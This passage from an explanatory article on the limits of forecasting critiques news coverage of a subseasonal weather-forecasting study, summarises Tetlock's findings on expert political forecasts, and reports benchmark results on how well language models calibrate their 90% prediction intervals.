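News reports of the Microsoft team's work were less cautious. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, says that the work challenges 50 years of chaos theory. In *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (Winn, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, the climatologist Judah Cohen, who helped develop the method, says that he never completely believed in the two-week limit. His reason is that the atmosphere keeps returning to certain patterns, each of which makes particular others likely to follow.

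Cohen's reason is sound and consistent with Lorenz's argument. The intrinsic limit applies to predicting the detailed state of the atmosphere from an earlier state. A forecast can give the third week from now a 29% chance of being among the warmest fifth, instead of the usual 20%, without predicting that detail. To challenge the limit, researchers would have to predict individual weather systems weeks ahead, which the Quest doesn't test.

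Other claims in the coverage are also too strong. Guan and colleagues scored forecasts for days 19 to 32, so their results don't support a "reliable six-week forecast". The method doubled a skill score, which Winn reports as a doubling of forecasting accuracy. For AIFS-SUBS in 2025, the average score rose from 0.03 to about 0.06, which means the average penalty fell from 97% to 94% of climatology's. Winn also says the forecasts beat climatological averages at this range for the first time, but ECMWF's routinely corrected temperature forecasts had done so in the same study.

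### People who forecast by judgement

Forecasters of politics and economics usually have no equations to run. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over nearly two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each question typically had three possible outcomes, such as more of something, less of it or no change. On average, the experts did little better than if they had given all three the same probability, and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. Chance is the baseline here, like climatology in weather forecasting, because it requires no knowledge of the present.

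The best forecasters in a later tournament, run for the US intelligence agencies, did much better, but mostly on questions about the coming year. Tetlock and Gardner report that these "superforecasters" were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results over much longer horizons, using judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders as the horizon lengthened. Political questions therefore differ in how quickly they become harder to predict, just as ocean temperatures stay predictable for longer than storms. The evidence for 25 years is thin because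 the experts, though numerous, were all forecasting the same world from two starting dates. These studies also scored probabilities of events, so they can't be used to judge how wide an expert's intervals should be.

### Intervals from language models

Language models can state an interval for almost any quantity. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 of them for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the size of a silver shortage. The models could search articles published up to August 2025, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026.

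No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, then Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. If errors are roughly Gaussian and the intervals correctly centred, the best model's intervals were about three quarters of the right width, and the worst model's about half. The models gave wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. Leaving the 90% target out of the instructions lowered GPT-5.4's coverage to 68%.

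An earlier test, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), used estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, instead of forecasts. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained 63% of the answers, and its 99% intervals contained 64%. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 500 other puzzles, brought the tested models' coverage close to the targets. A forecaster could correct a language model's one-month intervals in the same way, but for ten-year intervals would first have to wait ten years to measure the errors.

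These results probably understate what models can do by December 2026, since Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models in a family generally had better coverage than older ones. AI systems have also improved rapidly on other forecasting tests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. These are head-to-head scores, however, and a forecaster can do well on them without having the right coverage.

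None of these three tests separates interval coverage by lead time. QuantSightBench pools questions that resolve within weeks with others that take months, so its totals can't show whether the models widen their intervals enough as the horizon lengthens. To find out, researchers would have to ask the models to forecast the same quantities one month, three months and a year ahead.
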